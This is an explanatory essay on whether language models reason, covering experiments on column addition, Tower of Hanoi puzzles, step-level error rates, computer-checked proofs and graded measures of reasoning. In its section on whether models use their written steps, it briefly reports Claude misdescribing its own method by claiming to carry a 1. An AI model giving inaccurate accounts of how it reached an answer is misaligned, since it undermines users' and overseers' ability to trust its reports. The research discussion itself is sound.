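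To find out which steps matter, Dalton stopped the model from attending to particular lines while it continued a solution. Hiding a line that adds the carry, such as "5 + 1 (carry) = 6", did about as much harm as hiding a random line. Hiding both that line and the earlier line that produced the carry cut the final version's accuracy from 92.9% to 53.6%, while hiding two random lines cut it only to 78.6%.

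We would expect this if the carry is written in two places and the model can use either. But hiding both lines also changed digits in other columns and made the model less likely to finish, so some of the harm wasn't specific to the carry. The first version's accuracy fell about as far, to 57.1%, so reinforcement learning doesn't seem to have created the dependence on written carries.

### Following a supplied algorithm

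If written steps turn heuristics into an algorithm, a model that is given an algorithm should be able to carry it out in writing. Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues tested this in *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) with puzzles including the Tower of Hanoi. The solver must move a stack of disks from one of three pegs to another, one disk at a time, without placing any disk on a smaller one. To move *n* disks, you move the top *n* − 1 to the spare peg, move the largest disk to the target peg, and then move the others on top of it. This takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so five disks need 31 and eight need 255.

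Claude 3.7 Sonnet, writing out its reasoning, was almost perfect on the Tower of Hanoi with five disks. Beyond about eight disks, it and the other reasoning models failed almost completely. As they approached that point, they also wrote less reasoning, although they had room for more. Including the algorithm in the prompt made no difference on this puzzle or on Checker Jumping, a less familiar one in which two rows of checkers swap places.

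Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, objected that the study confused the ability to reason with the ability to write out a long list of moves. At roughly ten tokens a move, the 13-disk puzzle takes about 82,000 tokens, more than the 64,000 allowed. In someone else's replication, a model stopped listing moves "to avoid making this too long". When Lawsen asked four models for a program that solves the 15-disk puzzle, they usually wrote a correct one, though he ran only a few trials.

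The output limit can't explain most of the failures. Lawsen acknowledges that models collapsed well before reaching it, and says this is because they stopped early. But Shojaee and colleagues reply that with eight disks the first wrong move came at around move 40, and stopping early to save space doesn't explain a wrong move. *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (2025) reports no cut-off answers on puzzles of up to eight disks.

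The program is better evidence that the models know the algorithm than that they can execute it. Even that evidence is limited, since the Tower of Hanoi is a standard programming exercise whose solution a model could have memorized.

Lawsen also correctly objects that the original study counted unsolvable River Crossing puzzles as failures. In River Crossing, pairs of actors and agents have to cross a river under rules about who may be left with whom, which is impossible with six or more pairs and a boat for three. Shojaee and colleagues have since limited their analysis to five pairs or fewer, and point out that models mostly failed from three pairs on, although the three-pair puzzle takes only 11 moves.

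In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) repeated both tests with Gemini 2.5 Pro. The model reliably solved River Crossing with 100 pairs and a boat for four, but had trouble with four or five pairs and a boat for three, so solution length isn't what makes this puzzle hard. On the Tower of Hanoi, they asked for only a few moves at a time, which removed the problem of long outputs, but the model still began to fail at around eight disks.

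### Slips and hard steps

In *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models*, Utsho, Ameen and colleagues (2026) take a sudden collapse in performance as a sign that a model never had an algorithm. They argue that algorithmic reasoning should decline gradually and heuristics abruptly. They tested models including Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5 Pro on nine puzzles and found sharp drops in most of them. At the fourth level of difficulty on the Tower of Hanoi, only Gemini 3 Pro and DeepSeek V3.2 succeeded.

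But accuracy would also collapse if a model executed an algorithm with occasional slips. If it gets each move right 99% of the time, it completes the five-disk puzzle 73% of the time, the seven-disk puzzle 28% and the eight-disk puzzle 8%. Accuracy drops steeply because every extra disk roughly doubles the number of moves. Utsho and colleagues give the formula behind these figures, which is per-move accuracy raised to the power of the number of moves.

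Claude 3.7 Sonnet made its first mistake before move 50 with 12 disks, but after move 100 with 10 disks. A constant error rate per move wouldn't produce that difference, so the position of the first mistake is better evidence that the model wasn't applying the same method at every puzzle size.

*LEAD* (Pushkin and Abbé, 2026) measured errors step by step. It gave models the strategy and asked for one move at a time, each in a new prompt that contained only the current position. On the Tower of Hanoi with up to 12 disks, o4-mini's error rate was at most 8% at any step. Voting can fix errors like these. If the model answers repeatedly until one move is three votes ahead, an 8% error rate falls to about 0.07%, assuming there is only one wrong alternative and the errors are independent.

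In Checker Jumping, by contrast, o4-mini and GPT-5.2 got a few steps wrong more than half the time on larger boards, though most steps were almost free of errors. Voting makes such steps worse, raising an error rate of 60% to 77%. The usual mistake was losing or adding a checker while copying a long row of the same color. Different models failed on largely different steps. Having the models predict several moves ahead and combining the overlapping predictions let o4-mini solve 76% of puzzles with 13 checkers of each color, a size at which voting alone had failed.

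In column addition, each step is the same size however long the numbers are, so an ensemble that masters the 200 combinations of two digits and a carry can do every step. In this version of Checker Jumping, the model has to copy the whole board at each step, and the board grows with the puzzle. An ensemble that copies short rows perfectly may still fail on long ones. Written steps can therefore turn heuristics into an algorithm only if the heuristics can do every step reliably.

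*Planning with Transformers* (2026) describes a scheme for the Tower of Hanoi that stores a to-do list as text and shows the model one instruction at a time. Given "move three disks from peg 1 to peg 3", the model should replace it with three smaller instructions: move two disks to peg 2, move the largest disk to peg 3, and move the two disks from peg 2 to peg 3. The same short rule works for any number of disks.

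A system that works in small steps and votes on each one can solve much longer problems than a model can in a single written answer. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) describes one that solved the Tower of Hanoi with 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves. But much of the algorithm is in a program outside the model that keeps track of the position, requests each move and counts the votes, so the whole system executes the algorithm, and the model supplies the steps.

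All these models are older than the strongest ones of late 2026, so the problem sizes at which they failed are out of date. But the difference between occasional slips and steps that a model consistently gets wrong still matters for newer models.

### Proofs that a computer checks

In 2026, language models wrote many mathematical proofs that passed a proof checker, a program such as Lean that accepts a proof only if every step follows from axioms and earlier results by fixed rules. A long proof can contain thousands of steps. These proofs show that small errors need not ruin a long piece of exact work by a language model.

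The checker contributes a lot to this reliability. Suppose a proof needs 1,000 steps and the model gets each one right half the time. Without feedback, its chance of writing a flawless proof is one in 2¹⁰⁰⁰. If a checker rejects every bad step at once, the model needs about 2,000 attempts. The finished proof looks the same either way, so a reader can't tell from it how often the model was wrong.

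However, a checker can't find the proof. Many valid steps lead nowhere, and something else has to choose the useful ones. A random generator connected to Lean would also never get a false proof accepted, but it would almost never prove anything interesting. The model's successes are therefore strong evidence that it is good at choosing steps.

Proofs that pass the checker aren't evidence that the model chooses its steps by an algorithm. Together, the model and the checker never accept an invalid proof, but they may fail to find a proof that exists, whereas an algorithm has to succeed on every problem in its domain. The proofs also don't show how the model produced each step, because a step can be valid whether it came from heuristics, recall or an internal search.

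### Does the model use what it writes?

A critic may object that written steps are only for show and the real computation happens elsewhere. Models do misdescribe their methods, as Claude did when it reported carrying a 1. But Levy and colleagues argue that written steps can be essential to a computation without explaining it. Their example is a process that computes the sequence 1, 1, 2, 5, 14, 42, in which each number depends on the earlier ones. If the process added 10 to every number it wrote down and subtracted 10 whenever it read one, the page would show 11, 11, 12, 15, 24, 52. A reader would misunderstand these numbers, but the process would still depend on them.

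The objection claims both that the steps don't explain the computation and that the model doesn't use them. The written steps can hold the carry even if the first claim is true, as long as the second is false. We can test the second claim by changing the steps. Dalton took ten sums that two versions of Olmo 3 could answer correctly without written steps, and gave them steps that led to a wrong answer. The first version gave the steps' wrong answer on all ten sums, and the final version did so on seven.

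The text clearly affected the answers, but the models may have copied a total from the end of the steps without following the calculation. When Dalton cut the steps off two thirds of the way through and asked for the answer, accuracy was between 17% and 22%, compared with at least 98% without any steps. Perhaps the partial results led the models to the wrong numbers.

Other phrases, such as "wait, let's re-evaluate," look like self-correction but may do little when the model produces them unprompted. *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models* (d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) examined more than a million chains of thought from small models for changes of approach, which such phrases often signal. These changes occurred in about 6% of cases and seldom improved accuracy. Similar words can help, however, when someone else supplies them at the right time. When the researchers added a prompt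 to reconsider after answers the model was uncertain about, accuracy on a set of math problems rose by about 8 percentage points.

A more direct test would edit a single carry. In the written solution to 3,647 + 2,358, we could change "carry 1" after the units to "carry 0" and let the model continue. Column addition with the edited carry gives 5,995. Causal abstraction calls for this kind of swap, which is much easier to make on the page than inside the network because we know where the carry is. If the model still answers 6,005, it may have ignored the written carry, or checked it against 7 + 8 and corrected it. Hiding the 7 and the 8 would separate these possibilities, because the model could then get the carry only from the written step.

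## Can reasoning be a matter of degree?

A model that follows column addition but sometimes makes mistakes doesn't meet the requirement that an algorithm give the right output for every input. It still seems closer to reasoning than a lookup table with the same score. Graded accounts start from comparisons like this and describe how much, and in what respects, a system reasons. In a 2024 post that Beckmann and Queloz cite, François Chollet, who designed the ARC reasoning tests, wrote that "there's a continuous spectrum between reusing program templates you've learned, and actual reasoning".

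### What comes in degrees

The simplest way to grade reasoning is by the range of problems a system can handle. *The Reasoning-Memorization Interplay in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2025) treats reasoning and memorization as opposite ends of a spectrum of how widely a model generalizes. It reports that internal features in four models mediate between the two, and that adjusting these features while a model runs can make its reasoning generalize better.

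Reliability is how often a system succeeds within its range. The two are easy to confuse, because a system could score 90% by solving nine tenths of the problems every time or by solving each problem 90% of the time.

A good reasoner should also be stable, meaning that irrelevant changes to a problem don't affect its success. *RE-IMAGINE* (2025) incorporates this idea into a test with three levels. At "observe", a model answers problems from existing benchmarks, and it may have seen similar ones in training. At "mutate", researchers change names or values or add irrelevant information. At "imagine", they add new information or logic that the model must take into account.

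Reach is success on problems longer or more complex than the familiar ones. *Bridging Reasoning to Learning* (2025) proposes it as a test, and suggests that strong results on simple problems may be partly due to training data that contained those problems.

Compactness is a property of the mechanism, not of its answers. *Better Understanding, Understanding Better* (Wei, 2026) describes a view on which understanding a subject means having a short representation from which one can recover the relevant facts, rather than a long list of them. The hundred one-digit sums and the carry rule are compact in this sense. A rule that gives 7 as the answer to every question is even more compact but usually wrong, so compactness matters only in combination with success.

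### Four adders

Imagine four systems that add whole numbers:

- The first has a table with 9,000 of the 10,000 pairs of numbers from 0 to 99, chosen at random. It gives no answer for any other pair.
- The second always gets the last digit right and estimates the total to within 2%, with every error in that range equally likely. It answers with the number nearest its estimate that ends in the right digit.
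- The third uses column addition but slips in 2% of columns, and any slip spoils the answer.
- The fourth uses column addition and never slips.

This is how often each would be right on random sums:

| Adder | Two columns | Three columns | Twenty columns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial table | 90% | 1% | 0% |
| Estimate and last digit | 100% | 32% | Practically 0% |
| Column addition with slips | 96% | 94% | 67% |
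| Exact procedure | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The second adder is always right on two columns because the total is at most 198, which keeps the error in its estimate below 5. On longer sums, a 2% error soon becomes too large. The third adder's chance of success is 0.98² = 0.96 on two columns and 0.98²⁰ = 0.67 on twenty.

The second adder is therefore more reliable on short sums, and the third is more general, but a total score can hide this difference. On a test with 944 two-column sums and 56 twenty-column sums, both would get about 944 right. The second would get every short sum right and every long one wrong, while the third would get about 907 short sums and 37 long ones right. If half the sums were long, the third would score 81% and the second 50%. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) notes that rankings of AI agents (systems that act to complete tasks) also depend on which tasks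 are sampled and the mix of difficulty.

Short tests also understate improvements in reach. If a system gets each step right with probability p and never corrects itself, *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* gives the length at which its success rate falls to s as

length = ln s ÷ ln p

The third adder gets only half its sums right when they reach about 34 columns. Halving its slip rate to 1% would raise that length to about 69 columns, but would raise its score on two-column sums only from 96% to 98%.

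Real models don't make mistakes at a constant rate. In one experiment in the same paper, models received a list of words, each with a number. They were then given one word per turn and had to add its number to a running total without writing out any reasoning. Most were almost always right on the first turn, but even the best, Qwen3-32B, had made a mistake in more than half of its runs within 15 turns. Accuracy on individual turns also fell as the task went on. The researchers argue that such failures of execution don't show an inability to reason. Separate grades are compatible with this view, since poor reach needn't lower a model's other grades.

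Repeating the same problem separates the adders in another way. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, propose twelve measures of reliability, one of which is

outcome consistency = average over all tasks of (2p − 1)²

Here p is the share of runs in which the agent succeeds at a task. The third adder has p = 0.67 on every twenty-column sum, so its consistency is 0.11. A table that contained two thirds of the same sums would also score 67% overall, but it would always succeed or always fail on a given sum, so its consistency would be 1.

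Users may well prefer the table, because they can learn where it fails. But the third adder's low consistency also suggests that its errors are only slips. Repeating a sum can't fill in a row missing from the table, but if the third adder did each long sum five times and gave the answer that came up at least twice, it would be right more than 95% of the time, because two wrong totals would rarely match.

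Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models on two benchmarks and found that large gains in capability had brought only small gains in reliability. They measured practical reliability and don't claim to have measured reasoning.

### Two measures from a skeptic

Højer (2025), in *On the Notion that Language Models Reason*, defines two measures that could put numbers on a model's grasp of logic. Write P(· | x) for the probabilities that a model gives to possible next tokens after a text x. The first measure, ε, is a limit on how far these probabilities move when the wording changes but the logic doesn't:

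distance between P(· | x) and P(· | t(x)) ≤ ε, for every logic-preserving change t

The distance is half the sum of the differences between the two sets of probabilities. The second measure, δ, is a limit on how far the probability of a valid conclusion falls short of 1:

P(y | x) ≥ 1 − δ, whenever y follows from x by the rule under test

Both also work for sums. Suppose a model gives these probabilities:

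| Answer | After "36 + 59 =" | After "59 + 36 =" |
|---|---|---|
| 95 | 90% | 70% |
| 85 | 10% | 25% |
| 105 | 0% | 5% |

The distance is half of (0.20 + 0.15 + 0.05), which is 0.20, so ε is at least 0.20. The right answer gets only 70% after the second prompt, so δ is at least 0.30.

Measuring ε can reveal a weakness that accuracy doesn't show. Rabanser and colleagues measure robustness to rewording by dividing accuracy on the reworded tasks by accuracy on the originals. If we treat swapping the numbers in a sum as rewording, the partial table gets a perfect ratio, because it is right 90% of the time in either order. But for about 18% of sums, it has a row for one order and not the other. Højer's measure compares the two versions of each sum, so it would give the table an ε of 1, the worst possible value.

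But a table missing a single row would get the same ε, because Højer's limits must hold in every case. To compare imperfect systems, one would also want the average distance and the share of valid conclusions that get a high probability.

Another gap is that δ covers only conclusions that follow from the premises. A model could have a δ near 0 and give equally high probabilities to conclusions that don't follow. Chan, Zhao and Gaizauskas (2025), in *Position*, show that this happens. They describe two copying mechanisms that earlier researchers had found in language models. One picks the name that has appeared only once, and the other repeats the words that followed that name before. Given "If Ann had lunch, then Sam made dinner. Ann had lunch. Therefore," the two produce "Sam made dinner", which follows. If the second sentence is "Sam made dinner", they produce "Ann had lunch", which doesn't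 follow.

Chan and colleagues tried 7,600 prompts of each kind on 13 base models, which are trained to predict text but not to follow instructions. Most of the models gave the predicted conclusion to most prompts of both kinds. A test with only the valid prompts would have made them seem good at logic.

Højer himself denies that language models reason, regardless of how they score. He describes a model as a Markov chain, a process in which the probabilities of the next step depend only on the current state, here the text so far. Training rewards the model for matching the text it learns from and does not enforce logic. Low values of ε and δ would therefore show only that the model's predictions are stable. He prefers to call what models do "inference", in the statistical sense of prediction.

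He is right that the two measures can't establish reasoning, since a complete lookup table would score 0 on both. His argument from Markov chains is weaker, because a pocket calculator also has a finite number of states, each determining the next, and it executes an algorithm. The lack of a guarantee from training also doesn't settle what a particular network does. Small networks have learned modular addition from examples, and researchers have checked that some of them get every sum right.

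### Three tiers of understanding

Beckmann and Queloz grade mechanisms instead of answers. They distinguish three tiers of understanding, each with its own kind of internal organization.

Conceptual understanding connects the different ways one thing can appear. For example, a feature in Claude 3 Sonnet is active for descriptions of the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and for pictures of it. When researchers held this feature at ten times its normal maximum activation, the model claimed to be the bridge.

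A model with state-of-the-world understanding connects concepts into facts. Some of these connections are fixed, such as the one between Michael Jordan and basketball. Others have to change as the world does, such as Othello-GPT's record of who owns each square.

Principled understanding replaces many separate facts with a compact procedure that produces them all. The main example is a small network that replaced its memorized answers with a general method for modular addition. Beckmann and Queloz call this understanding "crystallized" because it is fixed during training. Fluid understanding would mean finding a new principle while working on an unfamiliar kind of problem.

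The higher tiers don't replace the lower ones. Beckmann and Queloz describe a language model as a "motley mix" of mechanisms that run in parallel, and compare it to a huge committee whose members vary greatly in expertise. Othello-GPT, for instance, seems to rely less on its internal model of the board near the end of a game, when simpler heuristics may be enough.

They also cite a 2025 study by Merullo and colleagues, who separated the connections a model uses on many kinds of input from those that matter for only a few. Removing the specialized connections suppressed the model's ability to recite text and answer factual questions from memory, but left its logical reasoning largely intact.

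So Beckmann and Queloz ask which mechanisms handle a given task and which tier those mechanisms reach, rather than which tier the whole model belongs to. This approach doesn't measure how much each mechanism contributes to an answer. *On the Reasoning Capacity of AI Models and How to Quantify It* (2025) tries to estimate the contributions by treating a model's answers as a mixture of reasoning, memorization and guessing. It finds stable mixtures with about 40% to 50% reasoning and 30% to 40% memorization. But when two routes lead to the same answer, as with Claude's two routes from Dallas to Austin, there may be no single correct way to determine how much each contributed.

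Arithmetic is hard to place in the tiers. Beckmann and Queloz cite the studies of addition in large models twice, first as evidence that such models have circuits like the small network's, and later as an example of a "bag of tricks". The right description depends on whether the rules belong to one compact method, and those studies don't settle that.

Beckmann and Queloz also give a reason to care about the mixture. People can override their heuristics and look for a few principles that explain many cases, which is part of why we trust someone who understands a subject. A model's success could come from such principles or from many shortcuts, so it doesn't justify the same trust.

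### A table with a perfect score

The most obvious objection to treating reasoning as a matter of degree is that a large enough lookup table would get the highest score. If its 1,000 missing rows were filled in, the first adder would match the exact procedure on range, reliability and stability for all numbers below 100. Block's conversation machine, which looks up its replies in a table, would do equally well in conversation.

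This rules out any account that grades only behavior on a fixed set of problems. Testing reach helps, because no device could store a table for twenty-digit numbers. But some domains are small enough to store in full, and for those the grade has to include the mechanism. Damage shows the difference in compactness. If the complete table loses one entry, it fails on one sum, but if column addition loses the entry for 6 + 9, it fails on 199 of the same 10,000 sums. An ensemble of waves described by one short formula would also get a high grade for compactness.

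### Where to draw the line

If reasoning comes in degrees, any threshold for calling something a reasoner may seem arbitrary. Some proposed thresholds are very low. According to *Language and Thought* (2025), a language model is in effect solving a reasoning problem unless the prompt and its output appear together in the training data as a single sequence. By that standard, the estimate-and-last-digit adder would easily qualify.

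Wei allows for several thresholds of understanding. A child who says that the sun's gravity keeps the earth going around counts as understanding why the earth orbits the sun, at least in a classroom. The same answer wouldn't be enough in a university seminar, because the standard is higher there, even though the child's understanding is the same. Wei's formal logic has a numbered level for each standard, from minimal understanding at level 1 and everyday understanding at level 2 up to an ideal that meets every finite level. It can also express that one person understands why something is true better than another does.

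This is a good answer to the charge of arbitrariness, as long as people state their standard. "Adds twenty-digit numbers correctly 99% of the time" is a clear standard, even though 98% would be equally reasonable.

But Wei's levels form a single scale, on which anyone who meets a higher standard also meets the lower ones. The four adders can't be ranked this way, because the second meets a standard of perfect accuracy on short sums that the third fails, while the third comes much closer to a standard for long sums. A graded account of reasoning therefore needs a separate threshold for each dimension.

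### Degrees and kinds

A more serious worry is that treating reasoning as a matter of degree hides a difference in kind. Getting better at copying names doesn't seem to bring a model any closer to logic. Chan and colleagues argue that a base model isn't trying to be correct, so its valid conclusions are coincidences and its fallacies aren't reasoning errors. They accept correctness as a fair standard for models trained to follow instructions, but warn that findings about base models may not carry over to instruction-trained models. The warning applies to many circuit studies, including Kim and colleagues' work on syllogisms, because they used only base models.

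In *Measuring AI Reasoning*, Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues (2026) divide right answers into three kinds. Memorization reproduces text the model has seen. Comprehension relies on learned associations that survive rewording. Reasoning is a search in which intermediate results determine both the next step and when to stop. They argue that a single forward pass can't carry out such a search in general, so reasoning needs written steps.

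On Nwadike and colleagues' view, a network that suddenly starts to generalize has reached comprehension but not reasoning. Beckmann and Queloz put one such network, which learned modular addition, in their top tier. They ask whether one compact principle covers all the cases, whereas Nwadike and colleagues ask whether the computation can continue for as long as the problem requires.

Nwadike and colleagues' example suggests that their boundary is gradual. A model that has seen three math questions of a certain type may have to reason to solve the fourth, but after 10,000 it may solve the next by something like muscle memory. If so, the change probably doesn't happen at one particular question.

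Floridi, Morley and colleagues (2025), in *What Kind of Reasoning (if any) is an LLM actually doing?*, accept that models' ability to recombine what they have learned lies on a continuum. They still call this statistical inference rather than reasoning, partly because nothing guarantees that it is correct. That can't be the deciding difference, because they count inferring rain from a wet lawn as reasoning, even though a sprinkler could have wet the lawn. Their better reason is that a model by itself produces a plausible explanation but doesn't test it against the world.

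A quality score can't settle whether something is an inference. *How LLMs Might Think* (2026) points out that inferences can be better or worse, so someone who bases a belief on a bad reason has still made an inference. Conversely, a lookup table can output perfect conclusions without inferring anything. The best graded account would therefore separate the kind of mechanism from how well it works. It would classify the copying mechanism as a general heuristic that ignores validity, rather than scoring it 50% for logic because half of its conclusions happen to follow.

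### What a benchmark would have to vary and report

A test that can separate these cases has to change more than the questions:

| What to vary | What to report |
|---|---|
| Length, well beyond familiar problems | Accuracy at each length, and the length at which it falls to 50% |
| Wording, order and irrelevant details | How many answers change, as well as accuracy |
| Repeated runs of each problem | How many problems always fail, and how many fail only sometimes |
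| Valid arguments and matching invalid ones | How often the model accepts each kind |
| Familiar rules and new ones explained in the prompt | Accuracy on each |

Difficulty also needs a scale that doesn't depend on which models are tested. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025) rates tasks by what they demand. For comprehension, the scale runs from tasks that require no language to tasks that require mastery of highly convoluted ideas. With ratings like these, researchers can report the level at which a model starts to fail, and they won't mistake a change in the mix of questions for a change in the model.

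Long problems also expose slips efficiently. The third adder would get a perfect score on fifty two-column sums about 13% of the time, and a tester could then easily mistake it for the exact procedure. On fifty twenty-column sums, it would practically never get them all right.

None of these entries identifies the mechanism. When researchers can access a model's internal activity, they should also report which problems the model starts to fail together after they remove a part of it, and whether swapping an intermediate result changes the answer as the proposed method predicts. When they can't, they should leave the entry for the mechanism blank instead of filling it in from the accuracy score.
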